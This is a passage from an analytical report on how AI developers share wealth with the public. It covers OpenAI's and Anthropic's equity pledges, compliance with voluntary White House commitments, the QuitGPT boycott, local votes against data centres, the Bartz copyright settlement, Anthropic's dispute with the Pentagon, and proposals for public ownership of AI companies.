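Those powers came from OpenAI's origin as a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity". The arrangement is odd because she is elected by voters in a state of about a million people, but it gave humanity someone with a right to object. A developer that starts as an ordinary company has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

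Elon Musk left the nonprofit's board in 2018 and later founded a rival developer. He sued for $150 billion over OpenAI's move away from its original purpose and lost in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that in September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, a 26 per cent stake would be worth $325 billion, though new share issues have probably reduced the foundation's percentage.

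A listing would make the foundation's shares easier to sell. The foundation could apparently sell ordinary shares to pay for grants and still appoint the directors, because its control rests on the special class of shares. But since its wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, it also has a reason not to press the company for anything that would lower that price, such as much cheaper access for poor countries. The conditions require directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding about safety, but not when deciding about prices.

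OpenAI's language about sharing has become looser too. In April 2026 it published new principles, and a comparison by the website index.vn found that they replaced many of the charter's commitments with suggestions for governments and the rest of the industry. The charter still has some force because Delaware's conditions require the company to follow the charter's principles.

### The pledges at Anthropic

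Anthropic has also made its promises in shares. It listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has yet to issue. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of gifts.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 5 per cent of the company, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Employees have pledged shares worth roughly $23 billion, and Anthropic would add about $53 billion under a matching scheme. The seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. If all of this happened, the total would be about a sixth of the company, compared with the OpenAI Foundation's quarter of OpenAI.

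The founders' promise is the largest of the three and the least secure. Anthropic describes it in its listing filing as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent with no legal force, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the promise in late October at the last private share price. Less than a month later, the listing raised the cost of keeping it by about 40 per cent.

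The pledge now averages $16 billion per founder. A founder who cared only about money would keep the pledge only if breaking it cost more than that in lost staff, customers and goodwill, which is hard to imagine for someone who could retire. The pledge therefore depends almost entirely on the founders wanting to give. They may well want to, since they made the promise without any obvious need to. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

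Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a firmer commitment because Anthropic has already transferred the shares. However, they went to a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it has not yet announced when the fund will start paying out. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a separate charity supervised by two attorneys general. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how it will govern its fund, and whether a later board could take the shares back will depend on those rules.

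Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Once they give shares to a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity holds and makes grants from on the donor's advice, they cannot take them back. But these funds don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year, so charities that run programs may wait a long time for the money.

### Free and discounted access

Developers also give away access to their models. Anthropic has pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, a programme in which early-career workers help nonprofits use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free Claude credits. Anthropic also offers 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for up to a year.

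These offers reach people without the long wait for founders to sell shares, and they cost the developer much less than their list price. They also bring in future customers. A laboratory that spends a free year building its work around Claude will find it harder to leave when Anthropic starts to charge, much like the country that scrapped its old medical system after accepting a developer's new one.

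The promises differ most in who could enforce them.

| Promise | Size | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | 26% of the company at closing | The foundation as a shareholder, and two attorneys general |
| OpenAI Foundation's first programme | $25 billion | Probably nobody for that exact sum, though the attorneys general could act if the foundation abandoned its purpose |
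| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company | Mainly Anthropic's own board |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of their shares | Nobody |
| Employees' shares, once in a donor-advised fund | Up to about $23 billion before matching | The charity that holds the fund |
| Free Claude for scientists | Up to a year | The recipients at most, and only until the offer ends |

OpenAI has also reportedly offered the US government a 5 per cent stake, which would go to one state rather than to humanity as a whole.

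### How companies kept their promises to the White House

Most promises to share are too recent to judge, but companies' promises about safety have a longer record. In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined how well all sixteen had kept them. Only one of the eight commitments is about benefits. Under it, companies promise to use AI to address society's greatest challenges and to help students, workers and citizens adapt to it. The study is therefore evidence about whether AI companies keep promises in general, rather than promises to share in particular.

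Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording. For each company and item, two of them looked for proof in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0 and Google with 76.7. Apple scored lowest with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3 per cent.

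The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The study also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but that is too high to fit the companies' individual scores.) The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34.4 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public information with the government. No company met the standard for helping citizens to understand the technology, one of the few items that concerned the public's share in AI. By contrast, all sixteen had published what their models can do, which also helps them advertise their products.

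A company could score zero without breaking its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A high score may also reflect work a company had already planned, such as testing its models for dangers. An earlier review by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the first seven signatories directly, also found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information. The scores are two years old, and companies may have improved since.

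The results are some evidence that reputation influences developers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. The best-known developers have the most to lose from bad press, so reputation could explain the gap. But they also have more staff to write public documents, and some commitments made little sense for companies that mostly do not build models.

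A reputation for keeping promises also requires people to agree on when somebody has broken one. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 decisions, largely because commitments such as "empowering trust and safety teams" were so vague. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. Promises to share money can easily meet that standard by specifying a sum, a date and a recipient, but the pledge by Anthropic's founders so far specifies none of them.

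## Disputes in which users, towns, authors and governments pushed back

Nobody can make Anthropic's founders keep their pledge, but people who depend on AI companies have sometimes made those companies change course or pay. In 2025 and 2026, users left ChatGPT in protest, towns voted against data centres, and authors sued Anthropic over pirated books. In a fourth dispute, with the American government, Anthropic was the weaker side.

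### Users who left ChatGPT

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to end its contract with Anthropic unless the company dropped its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network. A campaign called QuitGPT then urged people to stop using ChatGPT, and Euronews (2026) reports that the campaign accused OpenAI of putting profit before public safety.

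A single user has almost no power over OpenAI, since a subscriber can withhold only $20 a month and a free user even less. But the boycott started under better conditions than most. Leaving is easy because Claude and Gemini do much the same things for most people, and everybody could see what OpenAI had done.

The best figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives daily changes for the United States. The totals for Claude in the table combine two or three of these daily changes.

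| Measure in the United States | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, Saturday 28 February | up 295% on the day before |
| ChatGPT downloads, same day | down 13% on the day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, same day | down 13% on the day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, compared with the previous week | down 2% |
| Claude downloads, over 27 and 28 February | up about 107% |
| Claude daily users, from 27 February to 1 March | up about 27% |

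The 2 per cent figure is a better measure of what OpenAI lost than the 295 per cent rise in deletions that made the headlines. Very few people delete ChatGPT on an ordinary day, so even four times as many may be a tiny part of its audience. The 13 per cent fall in daily users also came on a Saturday, when people probably use chatbots less for work and school.

Claude's gains were large relative to its own user base but small relative to ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as big. If that ratio held in the United States, ChatGPT would have lost less than half of one per cent of its users even if Claude's 27 per cent rise had come entirely from them. Lee also notes that Claude had recently added a feature for importing a user's history from other services, which may explain some of the rise.

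QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants. According to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that number included people who had cancelled subscriptions, pledged to stop using the app or shared the news on social media. Even if all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost under 0.3 per cent of its more than 900 million weekly users. If they had all been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $150 million a quarter, or 1.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The true loss was presumably much smaller.

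Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising, so they cannot show how many people came back. By the third quarter Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI. I would be surprised if the QuitGPT boycott explained more than a very small part of that change, because it was a consumer campaign and businesses buy much of what both companies sell.

The campaign may still have changed OpenAI's terms. Within days Sam Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. He said OpenAI would amend the contract to bar the military from using its systems for domestic surveillance of American citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The timing suggests that the bad publicity mattered, though OpenAI's staff may have pressed for the same change in private. OpenAI kept the contract, which users cannot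 read or enforce.

### Towns that voted against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. Other counts differ slightly because they define a data-centre measure differently, but in all of them the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

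Ohio alone had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The measures varied a lot in strength. A breakdown by the election website Ballotpedia includes five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums (cited in Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Two measures in Illinois only expressed opposition. Others set zoning rules or required a local vote on any project above a certain size.

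A small town has little bargaining power against a company that can build elsewhere. It can withhold land, water connections and permits, but its refusal costs the company only the extra expense of using the next best site. If building in the next town would cost an extra $50 million, the first town cannot get more than $50 million for its consent, however much the data centre will earn. If the neighbouring towns also refuse, and the best remaining site costs an extra $400 million, that limit rises to $400 million. Forty votes therefore matter more if they happen on one day than if they are spread over ten years, even without any agreement between the towns.

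Companies had made offers before the vote. In January OpenAI promised to pay for the energy infrastructure its Stargate data centres needed, following a similar promise by Microsoft. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) found many details of both plans unclear. In an August letter to the governor of Texas, OpenAI (2026) wrote that AI infrastructure should "pay its own way". Amazon announced a $1 billion community investment programme in October, according to WSOC-TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026).

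The jobs on offer were mostly temporary. NPR's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that one project by Applied Digital, which is also building the data centre in Harwood, is expected to bring more than 1,000 construction jobs but only 200 permanent ones.

The public often paid for data centres' tax breaks. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is approaching $3.3 billion. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had already objected to this kind of help in April, when 66 per cent backed a measure requiring a public vote before the city created a tax-financing district worth more than $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

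### What secrecy agreements hid

Many towns negotiated over data centres without knowing which company they were dealing with. NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 states and found that in most cases local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and dealt with what looked like shell companies. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, also cites a study that found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres.

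In Mason County, Kentucky, a man who would not give his name offered the farmer Timothy Grosser $10 million for 250 acres. Grosser refused to sign an NDA that would have barred him from discussing the project, and he kept the farm. Another family in the county agreed to sell for $60,000 an acre, 50% more than the $40,000 an acre offered to Grosser. That family's land may have been better, but it is hard for owners to know when they cannot compare offers.

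Companies say they need secrecy to keep their plans from competitors. Bisnow reports that Neila Wilson, who oversees data-centre engineering at Visa, gave a franker reason at an industry conference. Once a seller knows who is buying, she said, "the price goes up exponentially". This is a legitimate business reason, but it also means that secrecy moves part of the surplus from the landowner to the company. A town that doesn't know it is dealing with Meta or Amazon will likewise underestimate what its consent is worth.

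Officials in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, kept a $1 billion Meta project hidden for more than a year, according to Wisconsin Watch. A state official confirmed to Type Investigations (2026) that Meta also required everyone involved in talks over its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana to sign the company's own NDA. One agreement between a company and a water authority in Georgia had even the company's name blacked out.

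Secrecy sometimes made things worse for the company once the news got out. Amazon's $3.6 billion Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona, became public through a leak to a local news site. Until then, few residents could have objected to Amazon, because few knew it was involved. The city council rejected the project after an outcry, and the surrounding county then voted to end such secrecy agreements 90 days before any county body votes on a project.

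Harwood shows how a town can lose its leverage through secrecy. The mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo signed NDAs with Applied Digital in July 2025. Residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September, according to Michael Swartz, who later led the campaign for the ballot measure (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). Applied Digital responds that it holds town halls and public forums well beyond what the law requires.

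Harwood voted on a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for later industrial projects of all kinds. The data centre was already being built, and the measure would not have affected it. The mayor argued that a city of Harwood's size could not afford the reviews and hearings. The measure lost by 325 votes to 105, and supporters blame a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). The vote was the industry's one win, but it was not much of an endorsement, since nobody asked Harwood whether it wanted the data centre.

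### What the towns got

Companies began giving up NDAs before the November vote. Microsoft did so in March, and Amazon and Google had followed by late October, when Meta was reviewing its own practice. Cooter (2026), in *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans*, takes this as a sign that protests were having an effect. WSB-TV, in *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026), links the changes to its own reporting on redacted agreements in Georgia.

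Bad publicity clearly played a part. But a company with a bad reputation in a town could also lose a permit, as Amazon had in Tucson, and several cities and counties had already paused construction. I doubt that the companies would have given up a useful bargaining tool just to be better liked.

Two days after the vote, OpenAI published a "community compact" and said it was responding to voters. Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, reports that OpenAI will pay for the electricity and extra infrastructure its sites need, with financial guarantees to protect other customers if it cancels a project. It will report water and electricity use and will not require officials to sign NDAs before talks, though it keeps exceptions for trade secrets and security.

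It has also committed $80 million beyond its taxes to Effingham County, Georgia. This includes $4.8 million to provide free meals to all 14,000 of the county's schoolchildren, or about $340 each. In Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI promises to publish a yearly report on hiring, community investment, water and energy.

These promises from OpenAI are specific, and some are valuable, but a county that wants to rely on them should write them into the permit. The financial guarantees are the most useful because they could protect other electricity customers even if the company ran out of money or changed its mind.

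A ban is harder to reverse. Governing reports that voters in Monterey Park, California, approved one that future city councils cannot overturn. The developer had already withdrawn, so the vote mainly stopped anyone from trying again. But a town with a complete ban can no longer bargain with developers. That will not bother residents who think no payment would make up for the noise and the power bills. Towns that would accept a data centre on good terms do better with a rule like one that passed in Wisconsin, which requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million. The company then has to make a public offer that a majority will accept.

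Ruddock reports that political groups funded by AI investors and executives spent millions of dollars on the elections and achieved little. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in construction. A statewide pause would be harder for a company to avoid than one town's opposition, because the company could not simply move to the next town.

### Authors and the Bartz settlement

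Authors could not withhold their books from Anthropic because it had already downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the company in August 2024.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that training a model on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, which requires no permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He then allowed the three writers who had sued to represent everyone whose registered books were in the two largest pirate collections. Less than six weeks later the parties reached a settlement in principle, and in September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

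The settlement pays roughly $3,100 for each of about 482,000 works, before lawyers' fees. Authors usually share this money with their publishers. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain any model.

The class action was decisive because a writer acting alone, who expected $750 or even $3,100, could not have afforded to sue one of the best-funded companies in the world. American law sets damages for each registered work copied at between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. With 482,000 works in a single case, damages could range from $362 million to about $72 billion. If Anthropic had seen a 90 per cent chance of paying the minimum and a 10 per cent chance of paying $30,000 a work, its expected bill would have been about $1.8 billion, so settling for $1.5 billion would have been reasonable.

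Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court decided a similar case in Meta's favour on training. He stressed that because the case was not a class action, his decision affected only the thirteen authors who had sued. He thought they had made the wrong arguments, and that others might win with better ones. Even if they had won, thirteen authors could not have threatened Meta with ruinous damages.

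The $1.5 billion was about a ninth of the $13 billion that Anthropic had just raised from investors at a valuation of $183 billion. The sum was painful, but it gave authors no stake in the company. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it gives Anthropic no licence for later copying and authors no continuing payments.

Although there were seven million copies, the class covered only 482,000 works. Some copies were duplicates, but the class also left out books not registered in time with the US Copyright Office, which probably excluded many foreign and self-published writers.

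The fair use ruling matters more for how future gains are divided. If other courts agree with Alsup, a developer can buy one second-hand copy of a novel for a few dollars, scan it and owe the author nothing. Anthropic paid $3,100 a work because of how it got the books, regardless of what they contributed to Claude.

Licensing deals suggest who can still bargain with AI developers. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per title to license their books to a technology company for three years. After the Bartz settlement, the biggest music companies settled lawsuits by agreeing to license their music. Universal Music settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio's rival Suno a month later. In December Meta signed agreements with several news publishers.

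These sellers control large catalogues or produce something new every day, much as Indonesia controlled new strains of a changing virus. A novelist who publishes one book every four years does neither. Without a class action, a union or a publisher that bargains for many writers at once, the novelist can withhold little that a developer would miss.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's limits on Claude would have kept the military from using it in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to drop them, President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out the company's technology within six months. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries (Fortune, 2026).

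Anthropic was clearly the weaker side in this dispute. It could withhold Claude, but OpenAI had agreed within hours to replace it. The government could stop buying from Anthropic and also damage its business with other customers, since a company that sells to the military might have to avoid Claude in that work.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. Its two-year Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, or $25 million a quarter, and by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $17.0 billion. The dispute also brought it new users, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, although Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on its business unclear. A smaller developer that depended on defence work would probably have had to give in.

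The courts have so far split. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

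The majority had a point about dependence, and hospitals and foreign governments that rely on a developer have the same reason to worry. But most of them cannot put the developer on a list, so they can only look for another supplier.

The government drew criticism, some of it from people who usually distrust regulation of business. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Jennifer Huddleston, of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, praised Anthropic for standing up to "potentially crippling" measures. Even Altman called the exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision", though his company kept the contract. A bad reputation would have hurt the Pentagon if other developers had refused to work with it or demanded much better terms, but its most important alternative supplier signed the same day.

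The angry public punished OpenAI instead, probably because people can delete ChatGPT and cannot delete the Pentagon.

The government may even have gained a reputation it wanted for not giving in. Like the chain store in Kreps and Wilson's model, the Pentagon deals with several companies, so giving in to one AI developer could encourage the rest to set limits of their own. If OpenAI's amended contract does rule out domestic surveillance, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, which cooperated, part of what it had refused a more defiant supplier. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should ask for limits quietly. The dispute may also hurt the Pentagon more slowly, if engineers avoid defence work or companies refuse to depend on government contracts, but nobody has measured these effects.

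### What reputation, votes, courts and exit achieved

| What the weaker side used | Time taken | Result | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users leaving ChatGPT, and bad publicity | A few days | A promise to amend one contract | OpenAI and the Pentagon |
| Publicity about data centres, backed by the threat of lost permits | About a year | Fewer secrecy agreements, offers on power bills | Each company |
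| Local votes | Months | Bans, size limits, votes on large projects | In some towns, only voters |
| Authors' class action | About a year | $1.5 billion and the destruction of files | Nobody, once the money is paid |
| Anthropic's lawsuits | About eight months by mid-November | One win and one loss | Higher courts |

Reputational pressure worked fastest, but its results were the least secure. It also required very little of the weaker side. Deleting an app takes a few minutes, whereas the authors needed lawyers willing to work for a year without guaranteed payment, and the towns needed volunteers to collect signatures. Citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the November measures (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

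The methods overlapped more than the table suggests. A leak about Amazon led to a council vote in Tucson, and news stories about power bills influenced voting in Ohio. A bad reputation hurt companies in the towns because voters and councillors could act on it. ChatGPT's users could act too, but as far as anyone has measured, too few did so for long enough to threaten OpenAI's income. The authors did not need public sympathy once they had a certified class and a fixed minimum payment for each book.

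Exit did the most for Anthropic, which had plenty of other buyers when the government turned on it, and the least for the authors.

Only the authors and a few counties got money. None of the four disputes gave the weaker side a continuing share of AI profits, partly because most of the people on that side weren't asking for one. QuitGPT wanted limits on military use, many towns wanted to be left alone, and Anthropic wanted to keep its own rules. These disputes are also unusually visible. A town that signed a poor agreement without ever learning the company's name would not be included, so the four cases probably make resistance look more effective than it usually is.

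## Proposals for public ownership and what surveys show

None of those disputes gave the public a continuing share of AI profits. In 2026, politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, along with OpenAI, suggested creating such a share by making the American public a part-owner of AI companies. Most versions involve a *sovereign wealth fund*, which Schena (2026) describes as a government-run fund that invests surplus revenue for long-term savings and economic stability. An AI fund would start with company shares instead of surplus revenue.

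### How owning shares differs from a tax, a gift or a windfall clause

A company can stop donating money, and one that has signed a windfall clause can wait until it owes hundreds of billions of dollars and then contest the payment in court. A tax is compulsory, but a developer that makes no profit owes no tax on profits, however valuable its shares become. Shares give their owner a claim on the company from the first day. If the company pays $10 billion in dividends, an owner of 5 per cent of the shares gets $500 million at the same time as every other shareholder is paid.

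A company transfers shares to the public only once, and it can do so before a large increase in AI capability makes it too powerful to hold to a promise. After the transfer, payment no longer depends on the company's goodwill.

Citizens may not receive any money even if the public owns shares in an AI company. A growing company may pay no dividends for decades, or it may overpay a supplier its founders own, which moves money out before other shareholders receive any. A public fund also belongs to a government, so citizens rely on politicians to pass the money on.

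### OpenAI's offer and Trump's "partnership"

Sam Altman has favoured public ownership for years. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) describes his 2021 plan for an "American Equity Fund". Companies above a certain valuation would contribute shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, and every adult would receive cash and shares. At that rate, a company would transfer about 22 per cent of its ownership in ten years and half in about 28 years.

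OpenAI's recent plans are much smaller. In April 2026 it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. According to Fortune (2026), companies would donate the shares voluntarily, and industry sources expected between 1 and 5 per cent. In June Trump told reporters that government stakes would create something close to "a partnership with the American public" and make people rich (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) links Trump's interest to growing hostility to AI among his supporters.

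On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, valued the stake at $42.6 billion and noted that other developers might have to give the same, possibly after an act of Congress.

The idea has made little visible progress since. When TIME raised it with Trump for an October interview, he answered "I might". According to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), another outlet had by then reported that Altman privately denied having such a plan. No company is known to have handed over any shares by early December.

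A stake of this size would be worth little per person. Five per cent of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion. If the government sold the shares and divided the money among about 345 million US residents, each would get a one-time payment of about $145. The median American user in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey valued a year of chatbot use at roughly the same amount.

### Sanders's bill

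Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. It would require each company to give the Treasury a 50% stake. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion to the Treasury. The company would pay no money, but existing shareholders' stakes would halve.

The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. It would therefore reach Nvidia, while a windfall clause signed only by model developers would not capture Nvidia's profits. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate those from their AI business.

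A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and at most four could belong to the same party.

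The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 per cent yearly payment from the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000. But the bill prohibits payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Cameron points out that technology companies typically pay dividends at about a tenth of that rate.

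| Public stake | Value | Per resident if sold | Per resident each year at a 0.5% dividend | At a 5% dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one $1 trillion company | $50 billion | $145 | $0.72 | $7 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic at late-November values | $122.5 billion | $355 | $1.78 | $18 |
| 50% of the companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,290 | $101 | $1,014 |

To give the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private owners would hold the other half. That is about 2.7 times Nvidia's current yearly profit. Cameron concludes that the government cannot both keep its votes and spend the proceeds. This is right about companies that reinvest everything, but less so about the case that worries supporters most, a company with extraordinary profits. Such a company would have more cash than it could usefully reinvest, and the fund could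 then collect large dividends without selling a share.

The bill's treatment of new investment is a more serious problem. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number to keep the public's stake at half. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it public, raises $10 billion from new investors. It is now worth $110 billion, of which the Treasury owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. The earlier private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion.

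Half of the new money has in effect gone to the public, so the earlier owners break even only if the company turns the $10 billion into $20 billion. This would hurt OpenAI far more than Nvidia, because OpenAI needs outside money to cover its losses. OpenAI could borrow instead, but heavy debts would make it more likely to fail. The revenue threshold is also abrupt, since a company would owe nothing on AI revenue of $199 million but half its shares on $201 million.

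Some critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. The bill would generally still treat a company that moved as American if its old shareholders owned most of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. The bill could not stop anyone from founding a new company abroad.

Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats did well in the November midterm elections, which may help a new version, but Trump could veto it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

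### Anthropic's position and a British plan

Anthropic has emphasised taxes more. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, financed by taxes on AI companies. Sanders's bill also quotes Anthropic as proposing a sovereign wealth fund to "shape the sector's behavior" and spread AI wealth more equitably. The bill uses the quotation to show that the industry likes the general idea, but Anthropic's proposal falls some way short of supporting a 50 per cent transfer.

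Most countries have no leading AI developer to take shares from. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) suggests that Britain instead take a share of the gains from AI when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create them. His proposed National AI Dividend Fund would do this by expanding an existing government fund for AI.

Britain's strongest leverage may be its electricity grid. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied for connections, and Byrne reports that companies such as Microsoft are getting connection dates as late as 2033. A company might well give up some shares to be connected five years sooner. The government would be asking for the shares while it still controlled something the company needed, as in Thompson's model of payment in advance. But a company that could build in Norway or Texas instead would give up shares worth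 no more than the extra cost of building there. Byrne's plan is also, so far, one MP's suggestion.

### Whether a part-owner would regulate firmly

A government that owns shares in a developer loses money when it restricts that developer. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) makes this point about decisions to limit a model's release. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that a fund might simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

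If a safety rule cut a company's value from $1 trillion to $900 billion, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $5 billion, so it would be tempted to weaken the rule. But the United States already taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, which gives it a larger financial interest in a profitable developer than a 5 per cent stake would. The stake might still matter more politically, because voters who receive a yearly cheque from AI companies may resent a rule that shrinks it.

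Sanders argues that the public must be able to slow AI down through ownership, and his commission would put people on company boards for that purpose. But his bill ties the yearly payment to the fund's market value, so everybody's payment would fall whenever the commission's actions lowered share prices. A fund that held non-voting shares, alongside a separate regulator, would avoid some of this conflict, but it would give the public less control.

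The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that putting government in the boardroom creates perverse incentives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

### Whether a stake would buy favours

OpenAI's offer raises a different worry, because a company can get something in return for a voluntary gift. Semafor suggested that the offer might improve OpenAI's relations with the Trump administration and reduce public anger at the industry. The administration has considerable power to help or harm AI developers. In the same week as the report, the Commerce Department lifted export controls it had placed on Anthropic's Fable model, and the Pentagon had already shown how much it could harm a developer that defied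 it. A company facing a restriction that would cost it $100 billion could sensibly give up $50 billion in shares to prevent it.

A law that took the same percentage from every large developer would largely solve this problem, because no company could claim credit for obeying it. The administration has so far preferred separate deals. It has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, sometimes by converting government loans into shares, according to the American Action Forum.

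### What happens when share prices fall

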